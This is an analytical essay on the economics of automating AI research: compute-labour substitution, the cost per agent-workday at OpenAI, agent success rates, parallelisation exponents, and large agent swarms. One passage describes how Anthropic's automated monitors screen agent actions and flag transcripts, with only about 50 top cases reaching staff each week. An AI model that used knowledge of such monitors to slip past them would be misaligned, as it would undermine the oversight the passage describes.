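The second model describes research on large models better, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that every company in every year had the one-to-three ratio of research to training compute that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would cancel out. If the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second. A constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed,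 and that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship the second model is meant to measure. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

The first model has a different problem. If raw computing power were the right input, adjusting for the size of the companies' training runs should not have changed the result, but the adjustment reversed it. This suggests that the size of the AI models matters, although −0.10 is not a reliable measure of how much. In both models, the headcounts also include staff who do no research, and the companies were growing so fast that it is hard to separate their response to prices from their general expansion.

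### Ways to get more from each experiment

People who doubt that experiments will hold AI research back have three replies. The most familiar is that researchers can test ideas on small models and predict the results for large ones. If a test at one-thousandth of the size is good enough, a GPT-4-sized experiment needs about 19 accelerators for a month instead of 19,000, and a million H100-equivalents can support about 50,000 teams instead of 52.

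But human researchers already work this way, so estimates of e from existing laboratories include the saving. AI workers would reduce e further only if they could extrapolate better than people. Whitfill and Wu make a similar point about their second model, in which a fixed ability to extrapolate multiplies the number of experiments by a constant and leaves the elasticity unchanged.

There is also evidence that small tests miss important improvements. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argue that advances in pre-training have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 a year in the largest. An improvement that helps mostly at large scale may look worthless to a team with 64 accelerators.

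A more promising idea is that workers with plenty of time to think could choose their experiments better. Suppose one test in ten leads to an improvement. If careful thought raised that to one in two, the same chips would produce five times as many improvements. Workers could also avoid wasting computing time by finding bugs before a run starts or stopping runs that are bound to fail. Both kinds of saving have a limit. If every test succeeded, the laboratory would get ten times as many improvements from its chips as it did originally, and choosing better couldn't raise the number further. Further progress would then depend on finding more valuable ideas, which is harder to quantify.

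Today's AI systems have not shown that they can choose research directions well. According to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers think AI is still worse than they are at picking promising directions. They credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was the better judge of which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

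OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Its computing power also grew a great deal over that period, as OpenAI noted, so the increase might not come from agents helping people get more from the same chips. OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

The last reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given level of ability is falling, ranging from Gundlach's 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year. After four years, a laboratory repeating the same experiments would need about a fifth of the chips at the lowest rate and a ten-thousandth at the highest.

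Laboratories, though, use the compute they save to train more capable models, and then have to test new ideas on those. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes research compute and training compute more effective by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run doesn't change. That number may even be falling. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year in the computing used for training runs and about 3.3-fold a year in the total stock of chips. If a company's stock grew at the same rate as the total, the number of runs of the largest size it could do would fall by 17% to 34% a year. Reducing the compute per experiment helps most when a team can learn what it needs from models of a fixed size.

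### Running workers and running experiments as separate inputs

Cunningham and colleagues treat human labour, the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute for experiments as three separate inputs to research. A shortage of any one could hold research back. They do not choose a formula for how the inputs combine, arguing that too little is known about how people and AI systems differ. The paper, whose nine authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the evidence from that pair's earlier study inconclusive.

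They use a rule about spending instead of a formula. If a company divides its budget well, the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of progress, so adding 1% to an input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the budget. If running AI workers takes 10% of the budget, 1% more workers add 0.1% to research effort. This holds only for small changes, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect of a workforce 1,000 times as large. But we could use it to infer from a company's accounts how much the company believes extra AI workers are worth.

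Those accounts are not public, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any laboratory spends on running models for its own research. They do quote OpenAI, which said when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have been at most 1% at the start of that period.

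The paper uses the rule to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. In the model, this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- how much algorithms improve in response to more research effort, which the paper puts at about 1
- how much research effort grows when AI systems become more capable
- how much more capable the systems become when algorithms improve, which the paper puts at about 6.5

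The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each point AI systems gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much coding agents help them to estimate that the productivity gain has been about 9% per point and is rising.

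Their spending rule gives a lower number, because it calculates the gain as the share of the budget spent on running AI workers, multiplied by 0.15 to 0.3. The multiplier comes from older research on how far extra running time can make up for a less capable model. At a budget share of 10%, the gain would be only 1.5% to 3% per point, and a laboratory would have to spend more than half its budget on AI workers to reach 15%. The engineers may have overestimated how much the agents help, or the multiplier may miss some benefits of a more capable model, such as better judgement about which experiments to run. If the lower number is right, improving the AI workers does little while most of the money still goes on people and experiments.

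### What researchers would give up

In November 2026, OpenAI published a survey that asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 members of the research organisation took part.

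The answers are hard to reconcile with an elasticity of zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace compute at all. In that case, a team already short of chips would lose 30% of its output if it lost 30% of its compute, even with the agents' help. Most respondents must think either that their team has compute to spare or that agents can make up for some of the loss.

These two answers aren't enough to calculate the elasticity, because different values fit them equally well. Suppose agents simply multiply the work that people do. If a team with agents could lose 40% of its members and still do as well as the full team without agents, it must be getting 1.67 times as much work from each person who remains. The other answer implies that the same boost to labour can make up for a 30% loss of compute. An elasticity of 1 fits both answers if compute has a weight of about 59% in the formula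 and labour has the rest. An elasticity of 0.5 fits just as well if compute has a weight of 48%, and so does an elasticity of 2.58 with a weight of 65%.

The survey also covers only agents that make a team somewhat more productive, over three months in which researchers could partly rely on experiments they had already run. Researchers willing to trade 30% of their chips for today's agents might refuse to trade another 30% for ten times as many agents. OpenAI's "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, who may need little experiment compute of their own. Since nobody had to give up any chips, the answers are better evidence of how much the staff value their agents than of how the agents affect research.

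### Data that would settle the dispute

Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, but varying the number of AI workers instead of people could lower the cost. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

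Doubling is probably too small a change to ask about. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 47% if it is 2.58. Managers can't judge progress finely enough to tell these apart. With 100 times the researchers, output would be 2, 10 and 35 times as high, respectively. People could only guess at the effect of such an increase, but a laboratory could test it by giving a few teams 100 times as many AI workers, because by the token count even 1,000 workers need only about 70 H100-equivalents.

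OpenAI's system of computing credits may already have produced evidence. When executives approve one request in full and a similar one only in part, comparable teams end up with different amounts of compute. A laboratory could check whether the team with less compute caught up by using its agents more. This would need no new experiments, though the comparison would be imperfect because executives presumably favour the projects they expect to succeed.

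Even a yearly breakdown of research compute into running AI workers, experiments and final training runs would help, because it would replace the constant ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. Laboratories would also have to publish the number of research staff and the size of their experiments relative to their largest training run. If experiments have grown in step with the largest models, Whitfill and Wu's second model is closer to the truth, and a datacentre will support fewer teams. If the typical experiment has stayed the same size while models have grown, researchers are learning what they need from small tests, and e will fall as algorithms improve.

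## What a day of agent work costs in practice

Every headcount estimate assumes a cost for running one AI worker for a day. Epoch AI's central estimate is that a worker needs 0.07 H100-equivalents, which would rent for about $3 a day at the price OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025. Chan and colleagues assumed that a worker writes 500,000 tokens a day, which would cost $5 at GPT-5's list price. OpenAI's two reports on its own research, from September and November 2026, allow a check on these figures because they cover both the value of the tokens that agents use and the hours they run. Based on these reports, a day of agent work costs hundreds of dollars at list prices.

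### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI valued each researcher's use of agents at API list prices, which are what outside developers pay for the same tokens. It reported that in mid-August the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 a day, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. By October, these figures had risen to $2,400 and $23,000.

This growth was recent. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, puts the median at about $50 in April and $150 in June, based on OpenAI's chart. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives $1,500 for September. The median rose almost 50-fold in the six months to September. Researchers ran their agents for longer, but according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI also named other causes, including a shift to more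 expensive models and changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

The two reports seem to express running time differently. In September, OpenAI divided the organisation's total agent time by its total human labour and got 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. The November figure of 5.7 is an average per researcher. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) describes it as a figure per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. If weekends count, a researcher who works five days a week has about 8 agent-workdays for each day at work, so the like-for-like increase since August would be from 3.1 to about 8.

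An average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher is 46 hours of running time, or about two agents running around the clock. Use is concentrated in parts of the day. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, and over a tenth had at least 16.

### A cost per agent-workday

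Dividing the median spending of $2,400 by the average of 5.7 agent-workdays gives about $420 per agent-workday, or $53 for each hour that an agent runs. But a few researchers spend far more than the rest, and the average includes all their running time while the median leaves out most of their spending.

The published figures imply that researchers spent an average of at least $3,260 a day. The top tenth spent at least $23,000 each, which adds at least $2,300 to the average. The next four-tenths spent at least $2,400 each, which adds at least another $960. This minimum assumes that the other half spent nothing.

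The real average is probably much higher. Log-normal curves often fit quantities that are spread very unevenly, such as incomes, and the one that matches both of OpenAI's figures has an average of about $11,400.

| Assumption | Average spending per researcher per day | Cost per agent-workday |
|---|---|---|
| Average equals the median | $2,400 | $420 |
| Lowest average that fits both figures | $3,260 | $570 |
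| Log-normal curve | $11,400 | $2,000 |

If OpenAI averaged spending over working days only but running time over all seven days of the week, each cost in the table should be two-sevenths lower. The $420 would become $300, and the $2,000 would become about $1,400.

For comparison, METR valued skilled human work at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours, in research described by The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At list prices, eight hours of an agent's time may therefore cost a third as much as eight hours of a person's time, or considerably more.

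### List price and hardware cost

When OpenAI runs its own models, it pays for the hardware rather than the list price, and Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 give a rough idea of the difference. Renting 480,000 H100-equivalents at $1.70 an hour each costs about $20 million a day. If they produce 19 trillion tokens a day, a million tokens cost about $1. That is about a tenth of GPT-5's list price, which was $10 per million tokens written.

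The ratio also changes over time, because a company can lower its costs without lowering its prices. OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol had helped cut the cost of serving users by 20%, and that other software changes had made token generation more than 15% more efficient, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. In OpenAI's own tests, its new Jalapeño chip generated 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at its peak as the commercial systems it was compared with.

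If hardware still costs about a tenth of list price, an agent-workday with a list price of $420 uses $42 of hardware, or about 25 H100-hours. Epoch AI's central, token-based estimate of 0.07 H100-equivalents per worker comes to 1.7 H100-hours a day. An agent-workday at OpenAI would use about 15 times as much hardware as that, or about 70 times as much if the log-normal curve is right. Larger models could explain much of the gap.

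List price is still a useful measure of what agent work costs a company that is short of chips. If OpenAI could have sold the same tokens to customers, it gives up revenue close to the list price when its researchers use them. A datacentre used only for research has no such sales to lose, so the cost of its agent work should be estimated from the cost of the hardware.

### How many tokens an agent-workday takes

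To convert $420 into tokens, we need a price for each kind of token. xpay (2026), an online directory of software services, lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Suppose that re-reading text already in the cache costs a tenth as much as reading new text, or $0.25 per million tokens. Suppose also that agents read 58 tokens for every one they write, as in RE-Bench, and that 96% of what they read is cached. Each million tokens written then comes with these costs:

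- $15 for writing them
- about $6 for reading 2.3 million new tokens
- about $14 for re-reading 56 million cached tokens

At a total cost of $35 per million written tokens, $420 pays for about 12 million written tokens, 24 times the 500,000 that Chan and colleagues assumed. Market prices give a similar result. IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens* cites an index of spending on language models that stood at $0.99 per million tokens on 5 September, down from more than $2 in June. At that price, $420 buys about 420 million tokens, of which about 7 million would be written.

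Both results are too high to take literally. Writing 12 million tokens in eight hours would require about 420 tokens a second, and 7 million would require about 250, but a common speed for leading models is 100. At that speed, an agent that never stopped to read or wait would write about 2.9 million tokens in eight hours. The researchers' models must therefore cost more than GPT-5.4, or their agents must read more than those in RE-Bench. With the same mix of reading and writing, prices about four times as high as GPT-5.4's would account for the $420.

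So about 3 million written tokens is a sensible upper limit for an agent-workday, unless OpenAI's researchers use unusually fast models. The true number could be lower, but 500,000 tokens would cost $420 only if prices were 24 times GPT-5.4's. With 3 million tokens per researcher-day instead of 500,000, Chan and colleagues' estimate falls from 20 million researchers to 3.3 million, before allowing for work that fails.

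### How often agents finish the job

Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. If they are right, the 5.7 agent-workdays supporting an average researcher are worth at least roughly one engineer, but we can't tell from 28 people's preferences whether that work is worth two engineers or five.

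Success rates give a better idea of how much of the running time is useful. October's rates without human help, 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, were up from 23% and 13% in March. Results for particular kinds of work, which EconoTimes dates to 1 August to 18 October, vary widely:

| Task | Finished without help | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.3 |
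| Answering technical questions | 72% | 1.4 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 2.9 |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% | 3.4 |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | 4.0 |

(The last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success.)

By broader category, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

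OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not fully explain the improvement. The rates also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, presumably because they expected the agents to succeed. Agents would probably do worse on a random sample of all research tasks.

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI system to classify whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on those tasks, the published success rates were too high. OpenAI updated the method for the November report, so the two reports' rates aren't directly comparable.

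### The cost of a finished task

Failed attempts, monitoring and human checking all add to the price of a finished task. If a company retries until an attempt succeeds, the cost is

(cost of running the agent × (1 + *m*) + cost of checking) ÷ *p*

where *m* is the extra computing used to monitor the agent and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

OpenAI has said that monitoring can use about 20% of the inference compute being monitored, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. In this example, a task would take a person six hours, which costs $900 at METR's rate. Someone spends half an hour checking each attempt, and 35% of attempts succeed. The table uses the lowest of the three costs above, $420 per agent-workday.

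| | Agent runs for two hours | Agent runs for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $105 | $420 |
| Monitoring | $21 | $84 |
| Human checking | $75 | $75 |
| Total per attempt | $201 | $579 |
| Total per finished task | $574 | $1,654 |

The agent is cheaper than the person if each attempt takes less than about four hours. Retrying will never work for some tasks. A company that instead hands every failure to a person would pay an average of $786 per task with two-hour attempts and $1,164 with eight-hour ones.

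When hardware costs a tenth of list price, human checking accounts for most of the cost of a finished task. An eight-hour attempt costs $50 to run and monitor, and a finished task costs about $360, including $214 for checking. A full-time checker could check 16 attempts a day, of which between five and six would succeed. Those successes would replace about 34 hours of human work, so each checker would support the equivalent of about four AI workers. For a company that owns its hardware, the supply of checkers would limit agent work long before the supply of chips did.

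Half an hour may be too little. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. For example, on 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026).

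These corrections also lower the headcounts. Suppose each attempt at a day's research takes one agent-workday, plus 20% more tokens for monitoring, and has a 35% chance of success. Chan and colleagues' 10 trillion tokens a day would then support about 5.8 million researchers if an attempt takes 500,000 tokens before monitoring, or about 1 million researchers if it takes 3 million tokens.

A fair cost comparison counts failed attempts by people as well as by agents. METR did this by comparing how much improvement each gets for the same money in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR calculated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work.

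METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on their own running costs and on experiments. The Decoder reports real gains of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. People would have achieved about 4% for $10,000, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1%. METR also estimated the budget at which a person becomes better value than each model, which ranged from $0 to $3,300. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and the agents started from code that people had already heavily optimised, where further gains may be harder to find. This is still a better test of an AI worker's value than running time, because it measures results and includes the cost of experiments.

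### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. If that number held day and night, the agents would do 90,000 eight-hour workdays of work each day. At OpenAI's October average of about two running agents per researcher, running 30,000 agents would take nearly 16,000 researchers. Epoch AI put the entire staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000 in 2025. Either Anthropic's staff use agents far more heavily than OpenAI's, or the two companies count agents differently.

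Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that many of the agents do short jobs. Its monitors analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August, or about one every 80 seconds for each of the 30,000 agents. A separate system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in every thousand, so Anthropic must produce 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, the average transcript would cover only three to six minutes of running time. Many of the 30,000 may therefore be helpers that another agent starts for a single step, and these shouldn't be counted as researchers.

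The cost per hour is probably also lower than at OpenAI. At $53 an hour each, 30,000 agents would use about $14 billion of tokens a year at list prices.

Very little of the monitoring involves people. Mint reports that every action passes through an automated check before the agent carries it out, and that about one decision in 47,000 is blocked. Anthropic's staff see only about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week. But this monitoring is for dangerous behaviour, so people still have to check whether the code works and the research is sound, which takes much more of their time.

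### What an outside check would need

The companies themselves reported all of the usage and success figures. OpenAI says its data cover most but not all of its agent use. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard methods for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

Anthropic gave METR, an outside research group, some access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued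 that publishing the details could help other companies speed up.

Staff surveys are a poor substitute for that evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and question framing.

To check the cost of an agent-workday, an auditor would need total spending, total agent running time and accelerator-hours used, all for the same people over the same days. Logs would have to separate the time agents spend writing from the time they spend waiting, and new text from cached text. To estimate success rates, the auditor could have experts grade a random sample of tasks, including those with unclear outcomes. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every few months would show whether the models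 had improved or researchers had delegated different work. The auditor would also need a record of the time people spend checking and correcting what agents produce.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed independent evaluators in the company, with about the same access as its internal risk teams. The evaluators could collect all of this data privately. Publishing only the accelerator-hours and hours of human checking per finished task would be enough to correct the headcounts, and would reveal little about how the company trains its models.

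## How much output each added worker brings

Estimates based on headcount assume that the millionth AI worker adds as much research as the first. Sceptics say it adds far less, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. If so, a workforce 1,000 times as large might produce only a few times as much research. Others reply that AI software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which suggests that extra researchers still add a good deal.

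### The parallelisation exponent

Economists usually express the disagreement as a power law, in which the pace of research depends on the number of workers, N:

rate of progress = constant × N^λ

λ (lambda) is the parallelisation exponent. If it is 1, doubling the workers doubles the progress. If it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted.

| Exponent | Output with twice the workers | Workers needed to double output | Output when 1,000 workers become 1 million |
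|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 32 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 126 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.4 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times | 16,000 times |

The disputes over hardware and tokens matter less if the exponent is low. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of AI workers OpenAI could run is 400,000 to about 300 million, a factor of 750. Across that interval, research output varies by a factor of 27 with an exponent of 0.5, and by a factor of less than 4 with an exponent of 0.2.

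The exponent also determines how many extra hours of work it takes to finish a project sooner. With an exponent of 0.5, a team of 100 finishes a project in a tenth of the time one worker would need, but uses ten times as many hours of work in total.

### Why extra workers add less

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A carmaker that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make twice as many cars, but a laboratory that doubles its research teams may not get twice as many algorithms, because two teams can discover the same one.

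A simple model shows how quickly this duplication can set in. Suppose a field offers 1,000 equally promising ideas and each worker picks one at random. A hundred workers will cover about 95 ideas, and 1,000 workers about 630. With 10,000 workers, almost every idea is covered, and the next 10,000 add almost nothing. A shared list of who is doing what would let 1,000 workers cover all 1,000 ideas, but additional workers would still have no new ideas to work on.

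Copies of one model would probably duplicate each other's work more than people would, because they tend to favour the same ideas. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that language models had derived from their papers. Based on ratings from 6,749 scientists, they found that models without a reasoning stage converged on a narrow set of similar ideas. A company would choose reasoning models for research, so the finding may not carry over. But Trammell also considers similarity a severe limitation of current systems, and says that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to fix this by training copies differently, perhaps until they are more varied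 than a human team.

Steps that have to happen in order set another limit. If they take up a tenth of a project's time, no number of workers can make the project more than ten times as fast, and the first 100 workers already make it nine times as fast. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. In AI research, the longest of these steps is often a training run, and Chan and colleagues note that large runs can take three months or more. Extra chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them, and faster copies shorten only the thinking between runs.

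Workers also need to learn what the others have found, agree on who does what and fit the results together. Trammell expects AI systems to do this much more easily than people. A new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew, and copies can exchange code and experiment records without years of training. He therefore thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together.

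### Finishing sooner and solving harder problems

In October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that headcounts mislead people about swarms (large groups of agents that work together). He accepts that swarms are good at getting through many problems quickly. But for problems that are too hard for a single agent, he concludes from experiments with larger teams that the gains from adding agents are logarithmic or weaker.

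Each tenfold increase in agents multiplies output by the same factor under a power law, but adds the same amount under a logarithmic law. Suppose the first doubling of the workforce raises output by 15% in both cases. After the workforce has grown a million-fold, output is 16 times the original under the power law and 4 times under the logarithmic one. If returns are weaker than logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and output may stop growing. Naam concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he says the data are sparse and may change.

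Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit his distinction well. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the biggest improvement came from using 10 agents instead of one, and larger teams added much less. In two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

Large teams may still be useful for research despite these results. A test score can't exceed 100%, so a graph of scores against team size has to flatten eventually, whatever the exponent for real research. A company trying to develop a better model before its rivals also gains a lot from reaching the same result sooner. And developers use the results of this year's experiments to build next year's model, so working faster now can make that model more capable.

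Toby Ord measured the speed advantage directly. Understanding AI reports his estimate that swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol have a parallelisation exponent of 0.5 to 0.7, similar to economists' estimates for teams of people. With exponents in that range, a million workers would be 32 to 126 times as productive as 1,000. Companies are getting better at training models to cooperate. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and performed worse when other agents sent them messages. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages.

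This may explain some conflicting results. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites tests on older models in which teams did worse than their best member. In September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams beat single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. A team also finished one task that no single agent did. This is evidence against Naam's view that teams mainly provide speed, though it comes from only a few examples. The advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way, and a lot of AI research is like this.

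Naam's lowest figure comes from OpenAI's research. The company's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If we treat this as a power law, the exponent is about 0.1. But tokens are a poor measure of workers, since a model uses more of them when it reasons for longer. A shortage of chips can also limit the number of experiments, however many agents propose them, and the extra tokens may have gone into choosing better experiments. The figure shows how little agents have changed the number of experiments so far, but it shouldn't serve as an estimate of the parallelisation exponent.

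### An estimate of 1.4

The more optimistic estimates come from the history of the field. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from empirical evidence that better AI could produce enough extra research to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. According to Naam, the paper's illustrative model has an exponent of 1, since twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the paper, later joined Chan and colleagues, who assume an exponent of 1.40.

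Chan and colleagues use a formula that is common in the economics of innovation:

rate of software progress = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour and λ is the parallelisation exponent. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A because better software supplies more labour. Progress then keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ ÷ β is greater than 1.

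The values 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β are averages over three fields, based on Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). For the ratio r, Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

We can learn more about r than about λ from history. When research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort, and many pairs of λ and β give the same ratio. A λ of 0.50 with a β of 0.36 fits steady growth just as well as a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01. But if a datacentre multiplied the workforce by 1,000, progress would speed up 32-fold with the first pair and 16,000-fold with the second.

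The choice of exponent also affects how fast progress would accelerate afterwards. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 17 months. In their calculation, software efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. With an exponent of 0.50 and the same r, each doubling would take 91% as long as the one before, and the tenfold increase would take about 44 months.

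An exponent above 1 is also surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double their output. That could happen where specialists help one another a great deal, but Ord says the exponent usually lies between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1.40 is therefore a poor basis for converting headcount into research output, even if the estimates of r are sound.

Those estimates also depend on a weak measure of labour. Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of people who published in a field, while Ho and Whitfill describe it as the number of papers. Both measures leave out people who train models without publishing, as well as ideas from other fields. For example, today's language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. If effort in those other fields grew more slowly, as Ho and Whitfill suspect for academic research, the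 true r is higher than their estimate.

Growth in computing power biases the estimates in the other direction. Researchers had many more chips each year, and some improvements, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, help mostly in large models. A method that counts only researchers attributes to them progress that extra chips made possible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r too high for a datacentre with a fixed number of chips.

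Ho and Whitfill also estimated r with computing power included, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled each year. If compute counts for two-thirds of research input and labour for the rest, r is just under 1. They then considered a company that adds AI workers without adding chips for experiments. If labour can partly make up for the missing chips, r falls by about two-thirds, which puts all their estimates below 1.

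### A ceiling on useful workers

Ho and Whitfill also point out that the standard formula sets no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel. With enough workers, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes. Economists developed the formula for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, but forecasters now apply it to workforces that grow thousands of times larger.

Trammell's alternative, in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), adds a limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of designing, building and testing. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology, and includes software that coordinates teams of agents. In his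 model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or parallelisation technology.

So the exponent may change with the size of the workforce. It could be 0.7 for the first 1,000 workers and close to zero for the last million. A datacentre owner who had reached the ceiling would gain nothing from running more workers until the tools improved.

Trammell distinguishes three outcomes once AI has automated research. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of workers, the standard model's predictions hold. If it rises more slowly than the number of workers but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. He doesn't claim to know which is most likely, but he thinks parallelisation technology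 has usually kept up in the past and a shortage of researchers has been the greater obstacle. A sudden thousandfold increase in researchers would test that technology much harder than anything in the past has.

### What large groups of agents have produced

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluid flow. The result remains OpenAI's claim, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, waits at least two years after publication before accepting one.

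If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous running by one agent. By a rough estimate from Ord's range for the exponent, 1,000 agents would have taken 12 to 18 days to do the same work, and one agent would have taken one to six years. This assumes that Ord's exponent holds for a much larger group on a different problem, and that a single agent could have solved the problem.

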